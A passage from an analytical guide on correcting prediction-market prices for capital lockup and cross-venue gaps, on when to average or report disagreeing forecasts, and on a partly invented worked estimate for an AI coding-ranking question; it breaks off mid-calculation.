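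Lockup at ordinary interest rates explains at most 1.8 points of the 4.7-point error. A return of 4 percent a year over 205 days gives an R of about 0.022, which puts the lower limit of the no-trade range for a 20-cent price at 18.2 percent. Page and Clemen calculated how impatient traders would have to be to ignore the mispricing. On the later half of the markets, they tested a rule of buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it. The rule earned 9.55 percent on average and stopped being profitable only at a discount rate of 25 percent a year. They call rates of 15 to 25 percent somewhat high, though they cite experiments in which people were about that impatient.

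Alternatively, much of the error may have had nothing to do with lockup. Bürgi and colleagues found overpriced long shots on Kalshi within days of closing, when the lockup cost is close to zero, and the same bias was probably present on Intrade. Page and Clemen's own results also don't fully fit the lockup explanation. With a savings rate of 5 percent, nobody motivated by profit should trade a contract with a year to run at prices above 95 cents or below 5, but Intrade's users did, and the most extreme prices were well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders may have been gambling for fun or trying to influence what others thought.

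### Near-certain contracts on Polymarket

Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the effect of lockup on prices from the effect of doubt about the outcome by studying contracts that were almost certain to pay. For months in 2025, traders could buy NO on whether Jesus Christ would return that year for about 96 cents. A buyer would have earned about 4.2 percent by the time the contract paid, roughly the return on a safe investment. The 4-cent YES price was therefore not evidence that traders took the possibility seriously.

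The researchers collected Polymarket markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week. For each length of time to settlement, they took the prices nearest to a dollar, assuming those contracts were almost certain to pay out, and converted the discounts into yearly rates. The very highest prices gave an average rate of 3.06 percent, and slightly less extreme cut-offs gave 4.36 and 6.89 percent.

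The researchers then tested whether these rates explained why distant contracts looked underpriced, using 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more from 4,273 markets without conversion. The gap between outcomes and prices grew by about 1.7 points for every 100 days to settlement. Adjusting the prices for the discount removed 48 percent of this growth at the lowest rate and 88 percent at the highest. When they estimated the rates on one set of events and applied them to another, the adjustment removed 56 to 93 percent.

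A higher assumed rate will always remove more of the pattern, so the 88 percent figure is not independent evidence for the 6.89 percent rate. Some of these contracts were also not certain to pay out. If traders saw a 2 percent chance that a 95-cent contract would fail, only 3 cents of its 5-cent discount came from lockup. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt makes their rates too high. Their sample also leaves out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, where doubt turned out to be justified.

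The same adjustment did little for forecast accuracy, as their results by time to settlement show:

| Days to settlement | Brier score before adjustment | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 0.032 | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| 30–60 | 0.063 | 0.27% | 5.2% |
| 60–120 | 0.085 | 0.34% | 12.0% |
| 120–180 | 0.086 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| Over 180 | 0.107 | 0.61% | 20.0% |

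The calibration error is the average squared distance between prices and the frequency of the events. It improved by up to a fifth, but the Brier score improved by less than 1 percent because most of that score comes from uncertainty that no adjustment can remove. Correcting a forecast that is off by d improves the expected Brier score by d². The gain at horizons beyond 180 days was about 0.00066, equivalent to fixing an error of 2.6 percentage points in every price. A correction of that size is worth making when the probability itself matters, but it won't show up in a record of a few dozen AI questions.

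### Simulated traders

Historical data can't show what the same market would have done with a shorter lockup. Antweiler approached the problem with theory in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, and Maresca tested an extended version of that theory on simulated traders.

In Antweiler's model, which Maresca summarizes, traders take part only if their expected gain exceeds what the money would earn elsewhere, and the two sides of a contract need different amounts of money. Someone who pays 18 cents for a YES contract worth 20 expects a return of 11.1 percent, while someone who pays 80 cents for a NO contract worth 82 expects only 2.5 percent for the same two-cent mispricing. If the money could earn 8 percent elsewhere, the YES buyer trades and the NO buyer doesn't, so low prices drift upwards. Antweiler proposes a remedy that goes further than holding interest, in which the operator would invest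 traders' money in a diversified portfolio whose returns matched each trader's attitude to risk.

Maresca extended the model to include traders with different attitudes to risk, who could put their money into government debt at 4 percent a year or into stocks that return 10 percent on average. For an event with a true probability of 5 percent and a payout two years away, the extended model predicts a price of about 11.5 cents, 6 points above the average trader's belief.

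The simulation used ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 in each market. Each copy started with $10,000 and a private sample of 200 random draws from an event whose true probability was 5 or 95 percent. The copies traded for ten rounds, then split their remaining cash between the safe and the risky investment. Maresca ran 400 markets, varying whether the event would resolve in four days or two years and whether positions earned interest.

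| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final bid-ask spread (cents) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The longer lockup added 0.72 points to the error, about an eighth of what the theory predicts. Paying interest cut that increase by 83 percent, to 0.12 points. When Maresca used the midpoint of the spread instead of the last trade, the increase was 0.40 points and could have been chance. The lockup had a much larger effect on participation. Without interest, the simulated traders put less than a quarter as much of their wealth into two-year contracts as into four-day ones, and paying interest made up most of the difference. Interest did not clearly narrow the final spread, so a long-dated price can be accurate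 even when there are few offers.

These traders may not behave like people. Maresca cites evidence that markets of language models price assets close to their true value and rarely produce bubbles. An earlier trial also included cautious traders, but they rarely took part, so Maresca left them out. The final simulation included no gamblers or fans, and no trader had a reason to pay too much for a long shot.

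### Why the estimates clash

The theory predicts an error of 6 points, the simulation found less than 1, and Intrade's 20-cent contracts were off by nearly 5. The no-trade range accounts for much of the difference between the theory and the simulation. After seeing the draws, the average simulated trader believed the probability was about 5.4 percent. With R at 0.08, a trader with that belief has no reason to trade at any price between 5.0 and 12.5 cents. The theory's price of 11.5 cents is near the top of this range and the simulated prices were mostly nearer the bottom, but the trader would have had no reason to push either price back.

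At 11.5 cents almost nobody would want to buy YES either. A buyer would have to believe the probability is above 12.4 percent, which requires seeing at least 25 successes in 200 draws when 10 are expected. That happens in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The theoretical price balances very little demand on each side, so a few orders could move it a long way. In a real market, the price stays at the top of the range only if someone keeps buying there.

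Lockup therefore seems to set how far a price can drift before correcting it becomes profitable, while other forces determine how far it actually drifts. Portnaya (2026) gives an example in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, which compares three Polymarket contracts from 2023, on whether Bitcoin would end the month above a certain price, with the probabilities implied by Binance options. The Polymarket prices were 6.3 points higher on average, and the gap was largest for unlikely outcomes and distant deadlines.

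Lockup should produce that pattern, but a contract that lasts a month costs its holder only about 0.3 percent in lost interest. Portnaya attributes the gap to speculators who wanted to bet on a rise. The evidence is thin because it comes from three contracts, and the gap is 11 points instead of 6.3 when measured with options on another exchange, Deribit. Still, it shows that overpriced long shots with distant deadlines aren't proof of a lockup effect.

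Maresca's comparison with Intrade also exaggerates the disagreement. Maresca attributes errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points to Page and Clemen's markets with more than 100 days to run. The 4.7 is their result for all markets, regardless of time remaining. The 10.9 seems to be the percentage of political events priced at 20 cents that happened, which makes the error 9.1 points. Page and Clemen show the results beyond 100 days only as charts. When Maresca extended their fitted formula to two years, it gave errors of more than 30 points, which Maresca considers implausible.

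### When to correct

The centre of the range differs from the price by at most half of R, so an analyst who can accept an error of 1 point can ignore lockup when R is below 0.02. At an outside return of 4 percent a year, that covers contracts that pay no interest and have less than six months to run, and contracts that pay 3.25 percent and have up to two and a half years to run. When R is higher, a simple rule would be to replace the price with the centre of the range. The table applies this rule to the evidence above, using the same outside return. The last row uses a simulated price that is 0.72 points above the true probability.

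| Case | YES price | R | Range | Centre | Best available answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket contract on a religious event, one year | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.2–4.2% | 2.2% | Near 0 |
| Intrade, 205 days | 20.0 | 0.022 | 18.2–20.4% | 19.3% | 15.3% |
| Intrade, 205 days | 80.0 | 0.022 | 79.6–81.8% | 80.7% | 87.4% |
| Simulated market, two years | 5.7 | 0.08 | 0–6.2% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The rule moves the first three prices in the right direction, though it removes only a small part of the Intrade errors. In the simulated market it increases the error from 0.7 points to 2.8. The price there was below R/(1 + R), where no profit-seeking trader would buy NO whatever they believed. For prices that low, or correspondingly high, the analyst should report the whole range and use a source without lockup, such as a forecasting site, to choose an estimate within it. For prices further from the extremes,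 the centre of the range is a reasonable estimate.

The corrected probability also depends on the return traders could earn elsewhere, which nobody observes. For a 20-cent price and a two-year lockup without interest, the centre of the range is 18.1 percent at the lowest rate Gebele and Matthes estimated and 15.7 percent at the highest. If the traders who set the price would otherwise hold stocks returning 10 percent, the centre is 13.7 percent and the range runs from 3.2 to 24.2 percent. A government bond yield for the same period is a sensible starting point because the analyst doesn't have to judge who is trading. The analyst can then repeat the calculation at 7 percent to see whether the answer changes enough to matter.

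An analyst who has already stretched a price with one of Le's slopes for distant contracts should skip this correction. A price on explosive growth may need both this correction and the adjustment for the changing value of a dollar.

Each venue's price needs its own correction before pooling, because R differs between venues. Suppose a question about 2028 trades at 22 cents on Polymarket, in a market that pays no holding interest, and at 20 cents on Kalshi, where positions earn 3.25 percent. With two years to run and an outside return of 4 percent, the corrected probabilities are 19.8 and 19.6 percent, so the difference in interest could explain nearly all of the 2-cent gap. If Polymarket paid 4 percent on the contract, its price would need no correction and the gap would widen to 2.4 points.

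## When to report a disagreement instead of averaging it

An analyst who has corrected every price for interest and lockup may still have several different numbers for one question. If trading costs explain the difference, averaging loses nothing. But if the sources disagree about how the event could happen, an average can hide that disagreement, which may be what a reader most needs to know.

### How far apart equivalent contracts usually are

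Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten real-money venues up to August 2025. They used language models to compare the wording, deadlines and resolution rules of contracts on different venues. A person who labelled 1,000 of the harder pairs nearly always agreed with the models. About 6 percent of the events had a closely related contract on another venue. Those events typically stayed open for several weeks, while the median market lasted just over a day.

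Two venues are at parity when YES on one and NO on the other together cost exactly a dollar. After allowing for fees and spreads, even the most heavily traded pairs typically stayed 2 to 4 percent away from parity, so the displayed prices can be further apart than that. Heavier trading made the gaps smaller but didn't remove them. Many pairs offered a riskless profit nearly all the time, usually because one venue's price was consistently higher. Others almost never did because fees absorbed the difference, as on Futuur, where the researchers assumed a 6 percent fee.

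Some gaps were much larger. Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who always entered the matched pair with the highest yield and held it until resolution. The trader made 15 trades in 800 days and earned 1,219 percent, or about 19 percent per trade. But Gebele and Matthes assumed a fixed fee and spread for each venue, and large orders would have moved the prices and earned less.

Gebele and Matthes blame these price gaps between venues on structural obstacles. Their main example is the 2024 US presidential election, where Kalshi's contract on a Trump victory depended on the inauguration and Polymarket's depended on the television networks' calls. Before the networks called the race, the two prices were about 3 cents apart on average after costs, and up to 7 cents apart for sustained periods. Gebele and Matthes argue that different beliefs can't plausibly explain this, because the result became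 common knowledge on election night. But the 3-cent average comes from before the calls, when nobody knew the winner and regulation kept many of the two venues' users apart, so the two groups' beliefs could easily have differed.

The study sorted events into 20 categories, including AI and computing, but it doesn't break the price gaps down by category. For AI questions, 2 to 4 percent is therefore only a rough estimate of the normal gap.

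### Comparing the gap with the cost of closing it

An analyst can check whether a particular gap is large enough to need an explanation. Let g be the gap between the midpoints of two equivalent contracts. At the midpoints, YES on the venue where it is cheaper and NO on the other cost 1 − g dollars together and pay 1 dollar. A trader who buys the pair also pays half the spread and a fee on each venue, then waits for the payout. The trade beats an outside investment only if

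g > half of each spread + both fees + R/(1 + R),

where R is the lockup cost. If the venues pay different rates of interest, R is the average of their lockup costs, weighted by the money on each.

Suppose both bid-ask spreads are 1 cent, the fees total 1 cent, and traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. The smallest price gap worth trading then depends mostly on how long the markets take to resolve.

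| Time to payout | Interest on positions | R | Smallest gap worth trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.003 | 2.3 cents |
| Six months | None | 0.02 | 4.0 cents |
| Two years | 3.25 percent | 0.015 | 3.5 cents |
| Two years | None | 0.08 | 9.4 cents |

A 4-cent gap is therefore surprising in a contract that pays next month but unremarkable in one that pays in two years without interest. Gebele and Matthes omitted the cost of waiting from their friction estimate, so part of their 2 to 4 percent may be a normal return on locked-up money. They also assumed that trades on Polymarket's order book were free, which stopped being true in 2026.

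If the gap is below the threshold, nobody would profit by closing it, so it isn't evidence of disagreement and the analyst can average the prices. A gap above the threshold may persist because traders can't use both venues, because only a few contracts are on offer at the quoted prices, or because the rules differ in a way the analyst missed.

With nested contracts, the test works only when the narrower contract costs more, because the broader contract can cost any amount more than the narrower one without creating a riskless trade. An analyst can't use it on the 39-point gap between the two Anthropic IPO contracts, where the broader contract had the higher price.

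The test doesn't work for a forecasting site or a panel either, because neither sells contracts. Someone who trusts a panel's forecast over an exchange's price can only bet on the exchange and risk losing the money. A gap between a price and a forecast can therefore last even when nothing prevents people from trading.

### The case for one number

A single decision needs a single probability. Suppose insurance against an event costs $3,000 and pays $10,000 if the event happens, so it is worth buying when the probability is above 30 percent. Two sources give probabilities of 20 and 50 percent, and the buyer finds them equally plausible. The expected payout is $2,000 under the first and $5,000 under the second, an average of $3,500. The average probability, 35 percent, gives the same expected payout, so the buyer can ignore the gap when deciding whether to buy.

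Friedman and Zeckhauser make this argument about the search for Osama bin Laden in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013). In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team put it at 95 percent and the deputy director of intelligence at 60 percent. Most others were near 80 percent, but a few were at 40 or even 30 percent. Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

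Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the plain average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69 percent. They would also have given less weight to the lowest estimate, because it came from a group told to argue against the evidence. The average of the other three is 78 percent. They think Obama gave the low estimates too much influence, either from caution or because people tend to fall back on 50 percent when a question is complicated. They argue that caution should affect how a person values the possible outcomes, not the probability.

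Reporting a range doesn't avoid the problem of choosing one probability. If an analyst says "between 40 and 80 percent" and gives no reason to prefer any part of the range, a consistent decision-maker has to treat it as 60 percent. If the upper figure is twice as credible as the lower one, the probability is 67 percent.

An average may not show how well informed it is, so Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend also reporting responsiveness, which is how much an estimate might change by a certain date as new information arrives. For example, two teams might both say that bin Laden is 70 percent likely to be in the compound. The first team sees equal chances that its estimate will be 60, 70 or 80 percent a month later. The second sees a 35 percent chance of learning that he is there, a 15 percent chance of learning that he isn't, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. Each team's possible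 future estimates average 70 percent, because a team that expects to raise its estimate later should raise it now. But the second team has a much better reason to wait.

The argument for averaging assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that when analysts have separate pieces of evidence, the right probability can be higher than any of their estimates. Extremizing tries to correct for this.

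### The case for showing the range

Keith raised this question for climate research in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996). Morgan, who has surveyed climate experts with Keith, writes in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgments than to combine them. Morgan says that when experts use very different models of the science, the combined result may not represent anyone's judgment.

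The way researchers choose experts also makes averages hard to interpret. Morgan tries to include every major point of view, not a representative sample. Suppose three experts think that current AI methods will soon stall and three think that they won't. The even split may reflect only who was invited. Inviting one more optimist would have moved the average without anyone learning anything new about AI.

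Morgan warns most firmly about calculations whose results aren't proportional to the probabilities used. Suppose a plan works only if an AI company meets its target three years in a row. In one source's model, the company has a 20 percent chance of meeting the target each year. In another's, it has a 60 percent chance. The years are independent in both models.

| Method | Chance of meeting the target each year | Chance of three years in a row |
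|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 0.8% |
| Second model | 60% | 21.6% |
| Average the two final results | – | 11.2% |
| Average the yearly chances first | 40% | 6.4% |

If the two models are equally credible, 11.2 percent is correct. Averaging first gives a lower answer because it assumes that which model is right can change from year to year, when the same model will be right in all three years. If an analyst publishes only "40 percent", readers who use it in such a calculation will get the wrong result.

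Friedman and Zeckhauser have a good reply to the objection about choosing weights. If analysts don't combine the estimates, a decision-maker who usually knows less about the sources will have to. An average that matches nobody's opinion can still be the right number to act on. Friedman and Zeckhauser also accept that analysts should describe several scenarios, as long as each has its own probability.

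That reply is convincing when one person has one decision to make, but readers of a published estimate may trust the sources differently or use the figure in other calculations, so they need the separate values as well as the average. Analysts can also carry each judgment through the whole analysis. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests this when experts may belong to different schools of thought. If every judgment leads to the same choice, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision.

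### A small gap does not make an estimate reliable

The distance between two sources reflects only the errors they don't share, so it can mislead readers who take it as a margin of error. Suppose each venue's error has a shared part, such as an overreaction to the same headline, and a part of its own. The table compares two pairs of venues, using root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| | Shared error | Each venue's own error | Typical gap | Typical error of the average |
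|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues whose traders watch each other | 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| Venues with separate traders | 2 | 8 | 11.3 | 6.0 |

The first pair's prices are four times closer together, but their average is less accurate. An analyst who reported "30 to 33 percent" for the first pair would claim far more precision than the evidence supports.

Morgan's slides show that for more than two decades, the error ranges on the recommended values for the speed of light did not include today's best measurement. They also summarize 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, in which people's ranges were generally too narrow.

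In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) stress the difference between the probability of a judgment and the analyst's confidence in it. The price gap between venues is a poor measure of either. Every venue can agree that an event has a 50 percent chance, and two venues can be 10 points apart on a question that one announcement next week will settle.

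### Who will lead LiveBench's coding table?

LiveBench is a public ranking of AI models whose operators regularly rewrite the test questions so that models can't rely on memorized answers. Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news article from 27 August, reports that Kalshi had a contract on which company's model would lead LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December. Anthropic's contract cost close to 60 cents, while a panel of eight had a median forecast of 35.0 percent for Anthropic and 36.7 percent for OpenAI.

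The article doesn't name the panel's members or give their forecasting records. It describes the "AI jury" as a group of experts from various fields, but the phrase would also fit eight language models. The panel would deserve a lot of weight if it were eight people with good records, but eight models with similar training data may be little better than one forecaster. The article also doesn't give the spread or volume of the Anthropic contract.

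Trading costs explain very little of the 25-point gap. Someone who believed the panel could have bought NO for about 41 cents and expected 65 cents back four months later. With the same spreads and fees as in the parity example, the costs would have been 2 or 3 cents.

Kalshi's rules might explain a little more. Nine companies had contracts, and all nine contracts pay nothing if any other company leads the table. The panel gave that a 9.5 percent chance. It was a realistic possibility because Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place with 82.47 points, 3.5 behind the leader. Its model was a modified version of Kimi K3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The panel expected new open models in the last quarter to raise the chance of an unlisted winner and lower the chances of all nine listed companies.

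Because of this rule, the nine probabilities should add up to less than 100 percent, and an analyst shouldn't rescale them to 100. Some traders may have overlooked the rule and priced the contracts as if one of the nine companies had to win. In that case, 60 percent would be the probability of an Anthropic win given that a listed company wins. Multiplying it by the panel's 90.5 percent chance of a listed winner gives 54.3 percent, so the mistake would account for about 6 of the 25 points.

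The rest of the gap probably reflects different views of what will happen before the deadline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was second with 83.94. Traders seem to have given this two-point lead a lot of weight. OpenAI had four of the top six models, and seven of the eight panel members thought a Codex version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI hadn't released, was the most likely thing to change the race. OpenAI uses the Codex name for its coding models.

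An analyst can investigate this disagreement. A Codex version would have to beat GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 2.05 points to overtake Claude Fable 5. The analyst could look up how much earlier Codex models improved on the general models they came from, and how often the company leading LiveBench in August still led in December.

If the analyst needs one number, the plain average for Anthropic is 47.5 percent. Giving the market three quarters of the weight, because the panel has no known record, raises it to about 54. Anthropic remains the favourite unless the panel gets more than about 92 percent of the weight. The panel had OpenAI ahead by only 1.7 points, while Anthropic's contract cost close to 60 cents, so OpenAI's was probably worth no more than about 40.

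The report should still give both figures and the reason for the gap. It could also describe how the estimate would change with events. Suppose the analyst sees a 40 percent chance that OpenAI will take the lead by the end of November. The estimate for Anthropic might then be 25 percent if that happens and 73 percent if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 54 percent. These conditional figures are invented, but a statement like this shows readers what to watch for, which an average can't do.

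### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Two forecasts can also seem to disagree when they are about different questions. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive are prone to this, because AGI has many definitions and some forecasts apply only if it arrives.

Suppose a forecasting site asks when an AI system will first pass a fixed list of tests, and the median forecast is 2035. A panel of experts uses a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform skilled professionals in nearly all office work. The panel gives this a 75 percent chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. These numbers are invented.

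The plain average of the two dates is between 2042 and 2043, but it doesn't answer either question. The panel's 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gives a 75 percent chance, so its overall probability of AGI before 2050 is only 37.5 percent. That probability reaches 50 percent in the year when two thirds of the conditional forecast has passed, since 0.50/0.75 is about 0.67. Correcting for the condition widens the gap between the two medians, from 15 years to 30 if that year is 2065.

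The different definitions might explain the whole gap. Suppose the site's forecast implies a 70 percent chance that a system will pass the tests by 2050, and any system that meets the strict definition would also pass them. Then the 37.5 percent forecast for the strict definition is consistent with the site's forecast if, given that a system passes the tests by 2050, there is a 54 percent chance (37.5/70) that the strict definition is also met by then. An analyst who finds 54 percent plausible has no disagreement to report, because the forecasts are for two milestones that would be reached at different times. An analyst who thinks the strict definition would be met within a few years of the tests being passed should conclude that at least one forecast is wrong and look for the reason.

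Someone using these forecasts should first decide which milestone matters. A school planning exams may care about the tests, while a pension fund may care about office work. Probabilities by a fixed year are easier to compare than median dates, because a probability can include the chance that AGI never arrives.

### Criteria for reporting a disagreement

The average is enough when the gap between prices is smaller than the cost of the trades that would close it. Above that, there is no natural cut-off. Equivalent contracts are typically 2 to 4 percent from parity, so a 10-point gap on a contract with less than a year to run deserves an explanation. For prices near zero, the ratio is more informative than the difference. Prices of 1 and 4 percent are only 3 points apart, but a reader insuring against a disaster would pay four times as much at the higher figure.

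Prices recorded at different times can show a gap that never existed, so the analyst should record both venues' prices at the same moment on several days. If the higher price switches between venues, the gap is probably noise, and averaging over the days will reduce it. If the same venue is higher every time, the cause could be a lasting obstacle to trading or a real difference of opinion. A persistent gap doesn't show which, so the analyst should compare the gap with trading costs before checking whether it persists.

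How to report a disagreement depends on its cause. When the resolution rules differ, the analyst should report the prices as answers to separate questions. When one price is out of date, the analyst should drop it. When the sources' forecasts differ, as they did on LiveBench, the analyst should name the event that would show which source was right. If the analyst can't find a cause, they can reasonably publish the average with both values beside it and say that the gap is unexplained.

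**Effect on a decision.** A gap between two market prices matters most when they lead to different choices. Suppose a training company can prepare a course on Anthropic's coding tools for $45,000, and the course will bring in $100,000 if Anthropic leads the LiveBench table at the end of the year and nothing otherwise. At 60 percent, the expected profit is $15,000. At 35 percent, the expected loss is $10,000. At the average of 47.5 percent, the expected profit is $2,500, so the company should go ahead if it has to decide immediately.

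If the company could first find out which source was right, it would prepare the course only if the probability was 60 percent. With both sources equally plausible, its expected profit would be half of $15,000, or $7,500. Finding out is therefore worth up to $5,000, which helps the company decide whether to pay for more research or wait for OpenAI's next release. The company would not have seen this option from the average alone. If the course cost only $20,000, preparing it would be worthwhile at either probability, so finding out which source was right would be worth nothing and the average would be enough.

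## A worked estimate for one AI question

The evidence so far supports a seven-step procedure: match the resolution rules, take midpoint prices at the same time, correct for lockup, choose weights, pool the estimates, vary the choices, and write the statement. Real AI contracts illustrate the first two steps, but an analyst often has to stop there because contracts with similar titles cover different questions on different venues. The examples for the later steps therefore use invented numbers.

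The invented question is whether a model whose weights anyone can download will be first on a certain public coding ranking at noon UTC on 1 December 2028. The analyst makes the estimate on 1 December 2026, two years before the contracts pay out.

### Step 1: Match the resolution rules

The analyst writes down the exact question before looking at any prices. Three markets on artificial general intelligence (AGI) with deadlines at the end of 2029 show why. Two are Kalshi contracts, from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*, and the third is Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*.

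| Market | What counts as YES | Price | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 44% | 3 April |
| Kalshi, any company | Any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI | 71% | 8 June |
| Manifold | A publicly demonstrated system meets a list of conditions, including expert-level work in at least five fields | 50% | 9 May |

The average is 55 percent, but it isn't the probability of any of these events. An announcement by OpenAI would also settle Kalshi's any-company contract, so the OpenAI price should never be higher than the any-company price at the same moment. The Manifold price doesn't limit either Kalshi price. Kalshi's any-company rules require an explicit claim of AGI and exclude phrases such as "AGI-level", but they don't require the system to pass a test. A company could claim AGI for a system that fails Manifold's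 conditions, and another company could build a system that meets them without calling it AGI. The Manifold market also had only ten traders.

Contracts on an OpenAI IPO differ in the same way as the Anthropic contracts did. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2025), a filing with the US derivatives regulator, defines a contract on whether a company will "confirm" an IPO before a given date. The Polymarket rules in Accrue's *OpenAI IPO by...?* depend on whether OpenAI "completes" one, and the contract resolves to NO immediately if a public company buys OpenAI. According to Dune, the prices for 31 December 2026 fell during June from 86 to 64 cents on Kalshi and from 71 to 53 cents on Polymarket.

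If OpenAI can't complete an IPO without first confirming it, dividing the Polymarket price by the Kalshi price gives the chance that an IPO confirmed by the deadline is also complete by then. The result is 83 percent for both pairs of prices, as a lasting difference in rules would produce. But the same division for the 30 September deadline gives 66 percent early in June and 63 percent later. For the rules alone to explain this, traders would have had to see at least a one-in-three chance that an IPO confirmed by that date would be completed after it, although confirmation and completion normally come only days apart. The rules probably explain part of the gap, and Kalshi's users may also have been more optimistic. An analyst who wants the probability of a completed IPO should use the Polymarket price and treat Kalshi's as a maximum.

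Similar prices don't prove that two questions match either. *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), an article in the Brazilian sports newspaper Lance!, reports that on 14 August Kalshi put Anthropic at 66.2 percent to have the best AI at the end of 2026, as decided by the LM Arena ranking. Two weeks later, Kalshi's contract on Anthropic leading the LiveBench coding table cost close to 60 cents. The prices are about 6 points apart, but LM Arena ranks models by users' votes, while LiveBench ranks them by how well they answer test questions.

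In the invented example, all four venues specify the same ranking, minute and definition of a downloadable model, so the estimate can include every price.

### Step 2: Take midpoints at one time

The recorded price of an IPO contract can go out of date within weeks. On 25 November 2026, Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026) reported that Kalshi's probability of an OpenAI IPO announcement by June 2027 had fallen to about 28 percent, from over 50 percent at the beginning of the month. It linked the drop to Anthropic's shares, which had lost almost 30 percent from their peak within a week of listing. An analyst who compared a Kalshi price from early November with another venue's price from the 25th could have found a gap of more than 20 points even if the two venues had agreed all month.

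Undated prices are just as risky. Accrue's copy of the Polymarket contract on an OpenAI IPO by the end of 2026 shows an undated price of 69.5 percent. Kalshi's price in late June was 64 cents, so Polymarket's narrower contract seems to cost more than Kalshi's broader one. A trader could apparently buy YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket for 94.5 cents and be sure of a dollar. Dune's prices for June show no such opportunity.

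The displayed percentage may also differ from the midpoint. For Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, Octagon AI, which publishes reports on prediction markets, listed YES at 48 cents, NO at 57 cents and an "implied probability" of 48 percent. The NO price implies a 43-cent bid for YES, so the midpoint was 45.5 cents. For the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, the same calculation lowers the displayed figure by only half a point. Lance!'s figures for which company would go public first were 90 percent for Anthropic and 13 percent for OpenAI, which add up to 103 percent even though only one company can be first.

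For the invented question, the analyst records these prices on the two exchanges within a few minutes:

| Venue | Buy YES (cents) | Buy NO (cents) | Best bid for YES | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (real money, pays 3.25 percent interest) | 23 | 79 | 21 | 22 |
| B (real money, no interest) | 31 | 73 | 27 | 29 |

At the same time, the price on a play-money market is 35 percent and the median on a forecasting site is 14 percent. The analyst checks again at the same hour on the next two days and finds almost the same gaps.

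### Step 3: Correct for lockup

The analyst assumes that traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. On venue A they give up 0.75 percent a year, so the lockup cost R is about 0.015 over two years. On venue B, R is about 0.08. The ranking settles the contract on a fixed date, so YES and NO pay out at the same time. The centre of each no-trade range is the price minus R × (0.5 − price):

- Venue A: 0.22 − 0.015 × 0.28 = 0.216, with a range from 20.8 to 22.3 percent.
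- Venue B: 0.29 − 0.08 × 0.21 = 0.273, with a range from 23.3 to 31.3 percent.

The correction shrinks the gap between the exchanges from 7 points to 5.7. Before averaging the prices, the analyst checks whether a trader could profit from the remaining gap. Buying YES on A for 23 cents and NO on B for 73 costs 96 cents, or 97 with an assumed cent of fees. After two years the pair pays a dollar, and A has added about 1.5 cents of interest. That is a return of 4.6 percent, compared with about 8 percent elsewhere over the same period. Traders have no reason to close this gap, so it isn't evidence that the two groups disagree.

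The forecasting site needs no correction. The analyst can't calculate one for the play-money market, but its traders probably believe the chance is somewhat lower than 35 percent.

### Step 4: Choose the weights

Equal weights would give each of the four sources 25 percent, and the analyst needs a reason for any other weighting. Suppose moving the price 5 cents would cost about $4,000 on either exchange, which gives no reason to favour A over B. The forecasting site has 60 forecasters, 40 of whom have updated their forecasts since the last major model release. The play-money market has 15 traders.

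The analyst gives each exchange a weight of 0.35, the site 0.20 and the play-money market 0.10. The ratio of one exchange's weight to the site's is 64 to 36, close to the 60/40 split that the experiments on incentives could justify. The play-money market gets half the site's weight because it has few traders and a distortion that the analyst can't correct.

These weights are judgements, and there are good arguments against them. Traders on the two exchanges can see each other's prices, so giving the exchanges 70 percent of the total weight may count one opinion twice. In the Good Judgment Project, polls had their largest advantage over markets when resolution was far away, which would support giving the site more weight. The analyst tests both objections with numbers in step 6.

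### Step 5: Pool

The table works out the log-odds pool.

| Source | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Weight | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue A | 21.6% | 0.275 | −1.290 | 0.35 | −0.452 |
| Venue B | 27.3% | 0.376 | −0.978 | 0.35 | −0.342 |
| Play-money market | 35.0% | 0.538 | −0.619 | 0.10 | −0.062 |
| Forecasting site | 14.0% | 0.163 | −1.815 | 0.20 | −0.363 |
| Sum | | | | 1.00 | −1.219 |

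The pooled odds are e^(−1.219), or 0.2955, and 0.2955 / 1.2955 is 22.8 percent. The linear pool with the same weights is

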